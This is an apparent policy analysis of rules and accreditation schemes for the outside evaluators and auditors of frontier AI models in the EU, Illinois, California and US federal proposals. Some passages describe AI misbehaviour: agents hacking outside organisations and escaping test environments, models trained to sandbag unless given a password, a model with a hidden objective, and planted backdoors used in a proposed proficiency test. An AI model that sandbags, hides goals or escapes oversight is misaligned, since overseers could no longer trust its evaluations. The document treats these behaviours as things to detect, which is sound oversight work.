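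The Model Report must also include at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, so the AI Office can check the evaluators' work as well as their credentials. Five samples can miss problems. In the office-network test, a broken tool spoiled 50 of the 200 runs, and five random transcripts would include at least one of those runs about 77 per cent of the time. Only 14 runs used the forgotten answer file, and five transcripts would include at least one of those about 31 per cent of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples and should do so whenever a result is close to a threshold.

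It has had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself, order corrections and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). It can fine a company with inadequate safety measures up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

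The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August, within a month of gaining its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set covered safety, security and independent external evaluations. The Commission didn't name the recipients. By October it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), which also raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment.

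Those incidents point to a gap in the Code's criteria. Its security requirement for outside evaluators covers protecting information, and neither appendix requires evaluators to know how to keep a model under test from harming real systems, which even the British institute got wrong.

The AI Office has not announced a decision on whether any particular evaluator was qualified, and it may not have the staff to check many. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Suppose ten developers each report twice a year on the four risks that the Code always covers, which are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. If three people took 20 working days to repeat each of the resulting 80 assessments, the work would take 4,800 person-days, about 60 per cent of the unit's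 year. Repeating five assessments, chosen at random, would take under 4 per cent and would show whether the original evaluators had got the right answer.

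## US state and federal rules on who may evaluate or audit

Congress has passed no law on who may test or audit frontier AI models. The federal government relies on voluntary promises, though several bills in Congress would go further. The first binding American rules come from two states. Illinois will require large developers to hire a competent auditor every year. California regulates the auditors but doesn't require any developer to hire one.

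### Illinois: a yearly audit by a competent firm

The governor of Illinois signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's earlier engrossed version, which may differ in places from the signed law, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and had revenue above $500 million the year before. They must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they set danger thresholds, apply safeguards, use outside assessors and protect their models from theft. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after first reaching this size, a company must hire an outside auditor each year to check that it has followed the rules.

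The auditor must have "demonstrated competence to perform the audit", including experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier-model safety. This covers the firm's past staff more directly than the people who will do the audit. If three engineers left a developer's safety team to start an audit firm, it would have hardly any history of employing such experts, and a cautious developer might not risk hiring it. The founders could argue that they employ themselves. A large accounting firm that once paid two safety engineers as consultants would meet the experience requirement even if neither worked on the audit, but the word "including" means that past hiring isn't enough on its own.

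The auditors need both auditing and technical skills, because checking compliance sometimes requires technical judgement. If a framework promises a biology test before every release, any careful auditor can check that a dated test report exists, but only someone who understands elicitation can tell whether the developer did more than give the model one plain prompt. The law also requires audits to follow generally accepted auditing standards, which accountants know better than most AI researchers do.

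Even a skilled auditor can find little wrong if a company's framework contains only loose promises, which are hard to break. SaferAI found promises of this sort in developers' safety policies. A technical expert would notice the problem, but the law requires the auditor to describe whether the company complied with its framework, not whether the framework was any good.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor, and the audit rules don't require anyone to approve the choice beforehand. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the findings. The rule on financial interests covers the audit organisation. The report has to disclose any conflicts of interest among individual staff, but a team member with shares in the developer wouldn't automatically be excluded.

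The audit report must also list everyone who worked on it, describe the method and include the lead auditor's signature. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a copy of the report with sensitive material removed. These disclosures may be the most useful part of the law for judging expertise. Confidentiality terms often hide an evaluator's best work, but published reports could let outsiders follow a lead auditor across several years and companies and see whether serious problems later emerged that the audits had missed. The law allows redactions to protect trade secrets, security and public safety, and a list of names seems unlikely to threaten any of these.

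The developer may restrict what auditors copy, remove or write down, and may make them read documents on its premises. These restrictions are reasonable for files about weapons or unreleased models, but an auditor who can't take notes will struggle to check a calculation later. California also requires auditors to keep the documents behind their results for ten years. A firm that wanted one audit to serve both states would have to negotiate the restrictions before starting.

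### California's register of auditors

On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws, AB 1405 and SB 813. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes them as two tiers, a compulsory register for auditors and a voluntary designation for organisations that want the state to recognise their expertise.

The enacted text of *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) covers audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. This probably includes checking whether a developer follows the safety framework required by California's 2025 frontier AI law, but probably not running a red-teaming contest or a stand-alone test of a model's hacking ability. The definition isn't limited to frontier models, so a firm that checks recruitment software could have to register, as could one that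 audits Anthropic.

To register, an auditor gives its name and contact details, the California laws it audits under, any certifications, a description of up to 500 words, and its standard operating procedure. The procedure must list the standards the auditor applies and explain the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate, reliable or valid. Registration requires no exam, minimum experience or certificate. The state must publish a notice that registration isn't an endorsement, but auditors must show their registration number in every advertisement, and customers could easily mistake the number for an endorsement.

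Once registered, an auditor has a duty of competence. The people it assigns to an audit must collectively have the necessary knowledge and skills, including any specialised expertise the subject demands. The European criteria also let a team combine its members' strengths. The state will mostly learn of breaches from reports, and may then investigate, strike the auditor off the register or refer the case to the Attorney General. An auditor's own employees are the most likely to know of a breach, for example if nobody on a biological weapons audit understood biology. The competence rule therefore depends heavily on the law's protection for employees, which forbids auditors to stop them reporting or to retaliate against those who do.

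The independence rules are more specific.

- An auditor can't take on a client if a financial, business or employment tie would reasonably be expected to impair its judgement. Reasonable pay for the audit doesn't count as such a tie.
- It can't audit its own work, such as a monitoring system it helped the client design.
- Nobody may look for or accept a job with the client while working on the audit.
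- For 12 months after leaving the client, a former employee can't work on an audit of anything they had material responsibility for or took a material part in.

Under the last rule, someone who ran OpenAI's agent monitoring until March 2027 couldn't audit that monitoring until March 2028. They could audit Anthropic immediately, and perhaps OpenAI's biology tests if they had no part in them. The twelve-month wait is a compromise. Developers release several models a year, so much of a former employee's knowledge of particular systems will be out of date when the wait ends, though they will still know where such systems tend to fail. Any shares they keep would fall under the first rule, which has no time limit.

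An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, while the enacted law bars this only during the audit. An auditor can therefore start job talks with the client the day after signing the report, and may have gone easy on the client with that in mind. The earlier rule would have discouraged this, but it might also have deterred engineers who didn't want to rule out job offers from the best-paying employers in their field for a year.

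The law treats licensed accountants as meeting its rules on independence and competence if they follow their profession's standards, which themselves require competence and due care. If the state decides that an accountant has broken the law, it refers the matter to the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates. The board knows what a proper audit file looks like but is less likely to know whether the auditors gave a model enough tokens to show what it could do, so it would need outside experts for that kind of complaint.

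### Designated verification organisations

Under SB 813, California's Government Operations Agency will designate independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are auditors that have shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI models and choosing methods to assess them. Developers are not required to hire an IVO.

The bill changed a great deal before it became law, and some descriptions of it are out of date. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) preserves the earlier versions. Under the first ones, the Attorney General would have chosen private bodies to certify AI models. A developer sued over a certified model would have had a complete defence, which a later draft replaced with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. A subsequent version would have created a California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission, but amendments in August removed it. GovBuddy's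 *SB 813* (2026) prints the enacted text beneath a summary that still describes the commission.

The enacted law provides a much smaller legal benefit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed an identified standard is relevant but doesn't settle the case. Designating a weak auditor would therefore do less harm than under the first version, under which an incompetent certifier could have helped a developer escape liability altogether.

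Applicants must submit their qualifications, the benchmarks and methods they propose to use, and documents that let the agency check their claims. The agency must write the criteria for judging applicants, and must at least consider whether an applicant can assess risks, manages conflicts of interest, is independent of the companies it assesses, and has staff or contractors with "sufficient technical expertise", though the law doesn't define "sufficient".

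California's independence wording closely resembles the European Code of Practice's, but it mentions only operational and management dependence on the company, not financial dependence. An IVO may accept market rates from the company it assesses, as long as payment doesn't depend on the result, and must separately ensure that money doesn't sway its judgement. An evaluator that earns 60 per cent of its income from one developer would therefore have a better chance of qualifying in California than in Europe.

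It is also unclear whether an organisation that only tests what models can do can apply. The law defines an IVO as a kind of auditor that checks compliance with state law, but under another clause an IVO doesn't have to carry out these audits to register. A California State Assembly analysis of the bill before the August amendments describes a second kind of audit, against an "advanced safety standard", which would have suited capability testers better. The agency will probably have to settle the point. If it reads the definition narrowly, groups like SecureBio, which have some of the scarcest skills in the field, might have no route to designation.

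Before it writes the criteria, the agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know what good testing involves, but they work for companies that IVOs would assess and might prefer criteria that a friendly auditor could meet. Including competitors helps a little, since a rule that favours one company may hurt another, but they all have an interest in cheap, undemanding audits.

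### When the rules start

Reports of the deadlines differ because the governor changed some of them nine days after signing the laws. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) requires the agency to publish the IVO criteria by 1 May 2027, eight months before the date in the law, and to open the auditors' register by 1 December 2027, 13 months early. It didn't change the ban on unregistered audits, which starts on 1 January 2029, so registration will be optional for the first 13 months.

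| | Illinois auditor | California registered auditor | California IVO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory? | Large developers must hire one | Anyone selling a covered audit must register | No |
| Evidence of skill | Demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting with safety experts | None to register, but the audit team must have the skills between them | Qualifications and methods, measured against the state's criteria |
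| Who judges it first | The developer | The auditor itself | The Government Operations Agency |
| Starts | January 2028 | Register by December 2027, ban on unregistered audits from January 2029 | Criteria by May 2027, no date for the first designation |

A developer choosing its first Illinois auditor could ask whether California has designated the firm, which would be better evidence of expertise than the firm's own marketing. This would work only if California publishes its criteria on time and then processes applications within eight months. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that California's choices in implementing its frontier AI law will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. The IVO criteria could have that kind of influence because so few other governments have written any.

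### The objection that the criteria are too thin

The Business Software Alliance (BSA, 2026), a trade association, wrote to SB 813's author on 25 August, the day after the amendments, to complain that the bill has "few objective minimum qualifications" for IVOs. Applicants don't have to show minimum experience, a record of successful assessments, accreditation by a recognised body, or independent validation of their methods. BSA argues that a state designation carries weight with customers and courts, so organisations of very uneven quality could receive the same official status.

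BSA represents 44 companies, most of which sell software to businesses. Its members include OpenAI, Microsoft and EY, an accounting and consulting firm of the kind that might sell audits. IVOs could report findings about many of these members. BSA's letter asks for tougher criteria for IVOs, but BSA opposes any state scheme for them and would prefer that companies manage AI risks through their own impact assessments. That is a reason to read the letter with care, but the gap it identifies is real, because nothing in the enacted text would stop the agency from accepting a well-written application from people who have never found a problem in a model.

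BSA also argues in the letter that AI auditing is too young for a state to endorse particular methods. This is hard to reconcile with its demand for validated methods and accreditation, since an accreditation body would face the same immature methods as the state. The two objections are consistent only if California should wait, which is BSA's conclusion. Waiting has a drawback, because developers are already hiring outside evaluators and relying on their findings. Jerry McNerney, the state senator who wrote SB 813, argued when the governor signed it that AI models need more oversight as the public learns about their risks, CIO Dive reports.

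The main reply to BSA is that detailed criteria in a statute would become outdated. In a June letter, the Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic and investment group set up by eBay's founder, praised the two bills together as a "thoughtful and durable framework". The enacted law can be durable partly because it leaves the criteria to the agency, which must review them regularly and update them as technology and good practice change. In 2024, a legislature might sensibly have required experience of running capture-the-flag puzzles, which were too simple for the most advanced models by 2025.

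Evaluation methods are also unsettled. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes effective assessment of AI systems as an open technical and policy challenge, and notes that it is still very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. A legislature that approved a specific method today would probably choose one that experts later rejected.

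This is a good argument against fixing methods in law, but a weaker one against all minimum requirements. Some requirements wouldn't date quickly, for example that applicants hand over three past assessments with the raw records, or take a practical test. In such a test, the agency could hide 20 mistakes in an evaluation file and require every applicant to find at least 14. An applicant with an 80 per cent chance of catching each mistake would pass about 91 per cent of the time, while one with a 50 per cent chance would pass about 6 per cent of the time. The result would be less certain if the mistakes were similar, because a team that misses one may miss them all. Examiners could write new mistakes every year to keep the test current without changing the requirement.

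The law allows the agency to adopt such a test by May 2027. The test would address most of BSA's complaint about competence without the agency endorsing one method.

### The November recommendations

The governor's order also asked the agency to consult national experts and recommend stronger laws. The resulting report, "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond", was published on 16 November, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Random Lengths News lists the four outside experts as Jason Goldman, who worked at Google and Twitter and was the first White House Chief Digital Officer, and the academics Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich.

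The report proposes compulsory safety standards for large developers and independent verification throughout training, development and release. Licensed IVOs would turn the standards into test procedures, carry out ongoing assessments, get enough access to the models, and give regulators their unredacted findings. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the state could revoke the licence of any IVO that no longer had enough independence or technical expertise. The report also recommends that the state consider assigning evaluators to developers itself. These proposals are not binding unless the legislature passes them.

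SB 813 already requires the agency to plan for suspending or ending an IVO's designation over doubts about its competence. An IVO that lost a voluntary designation might lose some clients but could keep working, whereas losing a mandatory licence would put it out of business. The state would therefore need good evidence of incompetence before revoking a licence. It would also need to collect that evidence regularly, because a strong team could quickly lose its best people to a developer. One way would be to repeat the practical test after a large change of staff. Reading the IVO's reports would be less reliable, because an expert and a careless evaluator can both report finding nothing alarming.

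State assignment of auditors is the most far-reaching of the ideas for evaluators. It responds to the complaint, made by other evaluators and repeated by Rif Saurous of METR at a California Senate hearing, that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies. Suppose ten licensed auditors could examine a doubtful model, and each independently has a 20 per cent chance of judging it acceptable. A developer that sounded out all ten first would have an 89 per cent chance of finding at least one that would approve it. If the state picked the auditor at random, the chance of approval would be 20 per cent. Real auditors share training and methods, so their verdicts would be less independent and the gap somewhat smaller.

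But assignment moves the judging of expertise from the developer to state officials. They would need to know which organisations can run biological assessments, which can break into a network and which have a current conflict of interest. The field is so small that a biological assessment might have only two or three candidates, and choosing between them at random wouldn't help much if one was clearly better. Officials could let the developer object to an assignment for stated reasons, such as a missing security certificate, and publish the objections. Developers know a lot about who is competent, and this would use that knowledge without letting them choose the evaluator.

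The experts also suggested funding CalCompute, a public computing service, through a surcharge on the fees that developers pay auditors. The surcharge would raise nothing from METR's work, because METR takes no money from AI companies. It would make paid audits slightly more expensive. If the law let developers choose between paid and unpaid evaluators, the surcharge might push some of them towards groups that rely on donations.

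### Federal proposals and voluntary promises

The six companies that signed the White House pledge in September have now agreed to deadlines, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic are to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls in place a month later. The pledges are voluntary, with no deadline for the auditors to finish, and the list of commitments includes no criteria for who counts as an auditor.

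The companies will therefore choose their auditors months before California publishes any criteria. They may well keep the same firms afterwards, since a new auditor would have to learn their systems. SB 813 also directs the agency to consult AI auditors as appropriate when it writes the criteria, so a firm hired this December could help define what qualifies it next May. The agency should ask those it consults to disclose which developers pay them.

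*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body that would test advanced models before release. The idea came from an essay by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who compared the body to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA makes individual brokers pass exams before they can trade for clients. An AI version would have to decide what an evaluator's exam should contain, which neither state has attempted.

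Rubio-Licht also reports that OpenAI is backing the FRONTIER Act, one of three main bills in Congress. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares the three, none of which is law. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in force, but their requirements for evaluators differ.

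- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards, so its evaluators would have no federal standard to measure a model against.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Officials would have to read a developer's evidence and decide, probably within weeks, which is the work of a safety-case reviewer.
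- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They would need the same mix of skills as METR's embedded staff.

Staffing any of these would be difficult. Hatheway (2026) writes in the opinion article *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that nearly 70 per cent of new AI doctoral graduates go straight into the private sector, and that most researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them. Hatheway concludes that there is no real enforcement if the only capable auditors are on the companies' payroll. The 70 per cent figure doesn't show how many graduates could evaluate a model, and METR and the British institute have both hired strong people outside the companies. But a self-taught red-teamer who had won every contest wouldn't meet the federal standard for computer scientists, so a new federal regulator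 would need a different hiring route or a budget for contractors.

The public knows little about who tests models for the federal government now. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests them under voluntary agreements with developers and concentrates on national security risks. In May, The New York Times reported that the administration was considering a larger role for the National Security Agency, the White House cyber office and the director of national intelligence, according to Hatheway. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the executive order that followed in June, which called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information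 about the framework. Until it does, outsiders can't check whether the testers are qualified or whether 30 days is enough time for testing.

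## Accreditation in other fields, and whether it would work for AI evaluators

A bank that hires people to attack its computers can rarely judge how well they did, and a court can rarely check a laboratory's measurements. Both rely on outside bodies to say who is competent. These bodies may recognise a person, an organisation or a method.

### People, organisations and methods

Certifying a person means confirming what they can do. CREST, a non-profit that sets standards for cybersecurity, certifies penetration testers. Candidates for its senior network-testing exam have to find known weaknesses. Testers who pass keep the certificate when they change jobs, so their old employer may be left with nobody qualified.

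Accrediting an organisation means confirming that it is competent to do specified tests or audits. BSI (2026), a British standards company, announced in March that the American national accreditation board had accredited it to certify companies' AI management systems, as the British and Dutch boards already had. An organisation can keep its accreditation when an auditor leaves, but this makes accreditation weaker evidence of any particular auditor's competence.

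Validating a method means showing that it measures what it should. A laboratory with a new way of measuring lead in water can add 10 micrograms of lead to a clean sample and check how much the method detects. If it detects only 6, the method is poor, even if the chemist is skilled.

In 2025, the British government considered ways to ensure the quality of AI assurance. According to ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models*, the government thought it might be too early for a regulated professional body and standard. Certifying particular processes, such as a performance test, would make the market more consistent sooner, but could be costly for firms.

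### Penetration testers

Penetration testing is probably the established profession closest to red-teaming an AI model. In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) runs a scheme called CHECK for testing sensitive systems. The NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024) requires every tester to have security clearance and a professional title from the UK Cyber Security Council, at "Practitioner" level for team members and the higher "Principal" level for team leaders. Leaders must also be permanent employees with a record of satisfactory work for customers.

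The standard sets no minimum number of years for either role. CREST suggests about 2,500 hours of relevant experience before its entry-level exam, 6,000 before the next, and 10,000 (five to six years) before the senior one. These are recommendations, so a fast learner can sit an exam early.

Until November 2024, the NCSC accepted approved exams as proof of skill. According to *Transition of CTL and CTM qualifications*, by The Cyber Scheme, one of the examining bodies, a tester now needs to pass a technical exam and an assessment of softer skills, which includes either an interview with peers or a written statement from an independent person. The Cyber Scheme explains that a company joining the scheme also needs two recent test reports written by a proposed team leader. After the company joins, the NCSC can get copies of its reports, and the company has to act on the NCSC's comments. This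 continuing review may be the most valuable part of the scheme, but it works only because the NCSC employs people who can tell a good report from a bad one.

The European Union has stricter rules for "threat-led" tests, in which testers secretly imitate a real attacker against a financial company's live systems for at least 12 weeks. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) requires outside testers to have:

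- at least five references from earlier assignments
- a manager with at least five years' experience of penetration testing and red-teaming, and two more testers with at least two years each
- combined participation in at least five such assignments
- detailed CVs, and copies of certifications that the market recognises as appropriate
- insurance that covers misconduct and negligence.

The regulation doesn't name a compulsory exam. Its main advantage over the EU's Code of Practice for AI is that a public authority checks whom a bank chooses. The bank must show the authority its evidence before signing a contract, and the authority can stop it. An AI developer chooses its own evaluators and explains the choice later. Both sets of rules make an exception when nobody qualified is available. A bank that uses the exception must take measures against the extra risk and record them.

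Testers must also limit their tools with kill switches tied to the agreed scope and dates, remove any malware afterwards, and leave out-of-scope systems alone. The Code has no similar rule for AI evaluators.

### Laboratories that measure the same sample

ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, requires a laboratory to write down what competence each job needs, show that its staff have it, authorise them for particular tasks and keep monitoring them. It doesn't prescribe a degree or a number of years of experience. The laboratory must also validate any method it has invented or altered, and estimate the uncertainty of its measurements. Accreditation covers only listed tests, so a laboratory accredited to measure lead in water can't claim to be accredited for pesticides in food.

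The standard also requires laboratories to compare their results with those of others where suitable comparisons exist. They often do this through a proficiency test, in which an organiser sends portions of the same sample to many laboratories and none of them knows the answer. The organiser usually scores each result with

z = (x − X) ÷ σ

where x is the laboratory's result, X is the accepted value, and σ is the spread that the organiser would expect among competent laboratories. Suppose X is 10 micrograms of lead per litre and σ is 0.5. A laboratory that reports 10.6 has a score of 1.2, which is satisfactory. One that reports 11.2 has a score of 2.4, which is a warning, and one that reports 8.3 scores −3.4 and fails. By convention, the warning zone starts at 2 and failure at 3, in either direction. If competent laboratories' errors follow a bell curve with this spread, about 5 per cent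 of their results will fall in the warning zone or beyond, but only 0.3 per cent will fail.

In a proficiency test, the accepted value can come from the recipe for the sample or from the laboratories' own results. If most of the laboratories share a faulty method, their results give a wrong accepted value, and a laboratory that measured correctly may fail. AI evaluators often share training and social networks, so a test for them should have an answer that the organiser planted.

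Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that an AI model is also a less stable sample than water. An organiser could deal with much of this instability by giving every team the same frozen copy of a model and asking for results from repeated runs.

### Auditing how a company manages AI

BSI certifies organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages AI, including who is responsible, how it assesses risks and how it corrects mistakes. A later standard, ISO/IEC 42006, covers the bodies that audit companies against ISO/IEC 42001 and builds on the general standard for bodies that certify management systems (ISO, 2025). According to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), it sets competence requirements for auditors and technical experts, including knowledge of AI, and rules on impartiality, conflicts of interest, liability and financing.

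Auditing a management system is different from testing a model. In the invented test of office networks, a broken tool and a low token limit produced a success rate of 27 per cent when the real one was about 55. Suppose the developer's procedure required a hacking test before release, a manager's signature, and extra safeguards if the success rate was above 50 per cent. A management auditor would find a dated report, a signature and a score below the threshold, so the company would have followed its procedure. A good auditor might ask how staff check their tools before a test, but probably wouldn't rerun the test or read 200 transcripts. An evaluator who did both would find the real success rate, but would learn little about whether the company will test its next model properly.

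An accreditation board checks BSI, BSI checks the company, and the company checks the model. The board therefore doesn't assess the model itself, though developers may be tempted to present a management certificate as evidence that the model is safe.

Standards for testers can be more specific when the thing being tested has a fixed specification. BSI's *ISO/IEC 19896-2:2026* (2026) sets minimum knowledge and skills for people who test encryption modules against two other standards, which define what a module must do and how to test it. Nobody has written equivalent standards for frontier model safety.

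### Schemes and proposals for AI testers

Firms that test AI products could apply for two new kinds of accreditation in 2026. Tarre (2026) reports in *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms* that CREST examines a firm's technical expertise, its testers' competence, its methods and the evidence behind its conclusions. Firms must already hold CREST's penetration-testing accreditation or apply for it at the same time. That requirement makes sense for security testing, but a biology tester like SecureBio would have to qualify in penetration testing, which it doesn't do.

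Singapore's scheme is easier to enter. The AI Verify Foundation, which belongs to a government agency, checks each testing service a firm claims to offer against official guidelines, according to its *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*. It also looks at the firm's record, finances and capacity, and asks for a commitment to do business in Singapore. It charges no fees, and accreditation lasts 12 months. AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026) reports that the first five firms, including PwC Singapore, were accredited in October, each only for specific kinds of testing.

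Alex Leung, a co-founder of Vulcan, one of those five, had said in May that many testers may simply run public benchmarks or generic jailbreak prompts against a client's system, which is a useful start but not enough (*New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems*, The Straits Times, 2026). Both schemes concentrate on AI applications, such as a company's customer service chatbot. Certification under either would not show that a firm can tell whether a frontier model could help someone make a pathogen.

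*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, proposes an accreditation programme for AI auditors. A basic level would cover AI systems, audit methods and ethics. Auditors could then earn endorsements in capability evaluation, alignment, control, information security, cybersecurity or biosecurity. Organisations would qualify through their certified staff and quality management. People without accreditation could still do limited jobs such as technical analysis, and academics could take extra training to become auditors. A firm that lacked some expertise would subcontract that work, and one lead auditor would be responsible for the whole audit.

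The paper also proposes an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after accounting scandals such as Enron's. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, was earning millions in consulting fees from Enron when it overlooked signs of fraud. Andersen was a leading firm staffed by licensed accountants, so certificates of competence couldn't have prevented this. The new AI body would set standards, inspect audits and withdraw accreditation. It could inspect an audit by having a second auditor repeat it with the same access and comparing the conclusions.

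Several contributors to the paper are from METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that might seek accreditation. This may be why the paper proposes that many of the oversight body's board members come from outside both the AI and auditing industries.

Evaluators' associations have written less about skill. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites elements of the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard, including disclosing conflicts of interest, reporting limits on access, letting evaluators choose their methods, and never tying payment to results. An evaluator could meet all these conditions and still design a bad test. The government institutes' International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has also published guidance for outside evaluators, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). Koivula and Tlaie would ask evaluators for a proven record in red-teaming and strong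 security practices, and would leave formal accreditation until standards exist.

### A proficiency test with a hidden weakness

A proficiency test for AI evaluators could copy the laboratories' approach. An organiser takes a model whose weights anyone can download, trains several copies to each have a serious hidden weakness, and records the weaknesses in a sealed file. One copy might write working malware whenever a request is in a certain format. The organiser trains other copies to have strange but harmless habits. Several teams then receive the same models, computing budget and deadline. For each model, they state the probability that it has a serious weakness, describe any they find and supply their evidence. The organiser opens the file and publishes the scores, counting missed weaknesses and false alarms separately because they have different consequences.

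A test of evaluators needs enough models to distinguish skill from guessing. Suppose about half the models have a weakness and a team has to say which ones. If there are five models and the team has to get all five right, a team that guesses would pass about 3 per cent of the time, but a team that is right 80 per cent of the time would pass only a third of the time. With 20 models and a pass mark of 15, the guessing team would pass 2 per cent of the time and the skilled team 80 per cent.

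*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise much like this. Most of the researchers worked at Britain's AI Security Institute or at FAR.AI, a safety research organisation. One team of three or four people trained models to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. They also made harmless decoys, some with quirks such as switching languages. A second team had to find the models trained to underperform.

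| Stage | Time | What the second team could use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, five simple models | 40 person-hours | Transcripts and prompting | Missed one of two underperforming models |
| Final, first phase, five harder models | 160 person-hours | The same, plus probes of the models' internal activity | 1 of 5 models classified correctly |
| Final, second phase, same five models | 80 person-hours | Further training of the models | 2 of 5 classified correctly |

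In the first phase, the second team flagged only one of the two underperforming models and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. Flagging all five without examining them would have classified two correctly, the same number the team got right in the end.

The most useful result was that training an underperforming model on a single correct answer to a test question restored its full ability every time. But this sometimes raised the scores of harmless models too, so the method was better at removing underperformance than at detecting it. Models trained to perform well only when given a password may also be easier to unlock than models that hide their ability for their own reasons.

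Taylor and colleagues had only one team of investigators, so they couldn't tell whether the low score came from a weak team or from a task that nobody could do with current methods, and they don't estimate detection rates. The organiser of a laboratory proficiency test knows that a competent chemist can measure lead. The organiser of a test for AI evaluators would first have to find weaknesses that some teams catch and others miss, and should mix easy models with hard ones. In an earlier exercise at Anthropic, four teams examined one model with a hidden objective. Three found it, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, did not. Teams in a proficiency test need equal access, or their scores will partly reflect differences in access.

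Such tests also take time. Taylor and colleagues' investigators spent 240 person-hours on the five final models, so at that rate 20 models would take 960, or six weeks for a team of four. Evaluators with a queue of unreleased models might not volunteer unless developers or regulators paid for the time or gave weight to the results.

### Whether accreditation would work

The case for accreditation is that many people who rely on evaluators' findings can't judge which evaluators are good. Accreditation would give California something to check when designating verification organisations, and would give evaluators a reason to document their methods and fix their weaknesses.

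One objection is that methods change within months. The NCSC reviews the CHECK standard between October and December and publishes changes the following February, so a problem noticed in March would wait almost a year. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that a standard should set fixed goals and let practices change, and ISO/IEC 17025 shows that this can work. The current version dates from 2017, but it covers methods invented since then because it requires laboratories to validate whatever methods they use. Singapore's 12-month limit also helps.

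However, someone still has to decide whether a new method is valid. If the accreditor can't, a standard that sets general goals will let weak evaluators through. The accreditor would need experts as good as the NCSC's, and would have to recruit them from the same small pool as evaluators and developers. Government testing institutes are the obvious place to find them, but staff who worked as examiners would have less time to test models.

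Exams also tend to reward knowledge of familiar problems, as CREST's search for known weaknesses does. That is a reasonable minimum, since a tester who misses familiar problems will probably miss new ones too. But if a certificate is worth money, people will train for the exam, and the syllabus won't cover new dangers. Tests with planted weaknesses have the same limit, because organisers can plant only those they have thought of. Accreditors could also ask each applicant for a finding that surprised a developer, with the developer's confirmation. METR could offer the previously unknown vulnerabilities it found in Anthropic's monitoring system. Newcomers wouldn't have such a finding yet, so it should count in an applicant's favour but not be required.

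The third objection is that accreditation could shrink a field that is already too small. Copying the EU's rule for bank testers would do this, because a manager with five years' experience of testing AI agents would have started in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Insurance could be another obstacle. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that auditors may refuse to examine the riskiest systems if they could face lawsuits far larger than their fees, and suggests carefully limited legal protection for auditors who follow good practice.

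Singapore's free applications and the proposed limited roles for unaccredited people would lower the barrier to entry. Accreditors could also begin with skills that already have settled standards elsewhere, such as protecting confidential files, keeping records, and stopping a test from reaching real systems. They could wait to accredit skill at eliciting a model's abilities or judging its motives until proficiency tests can distinguish good teams from bad ones.

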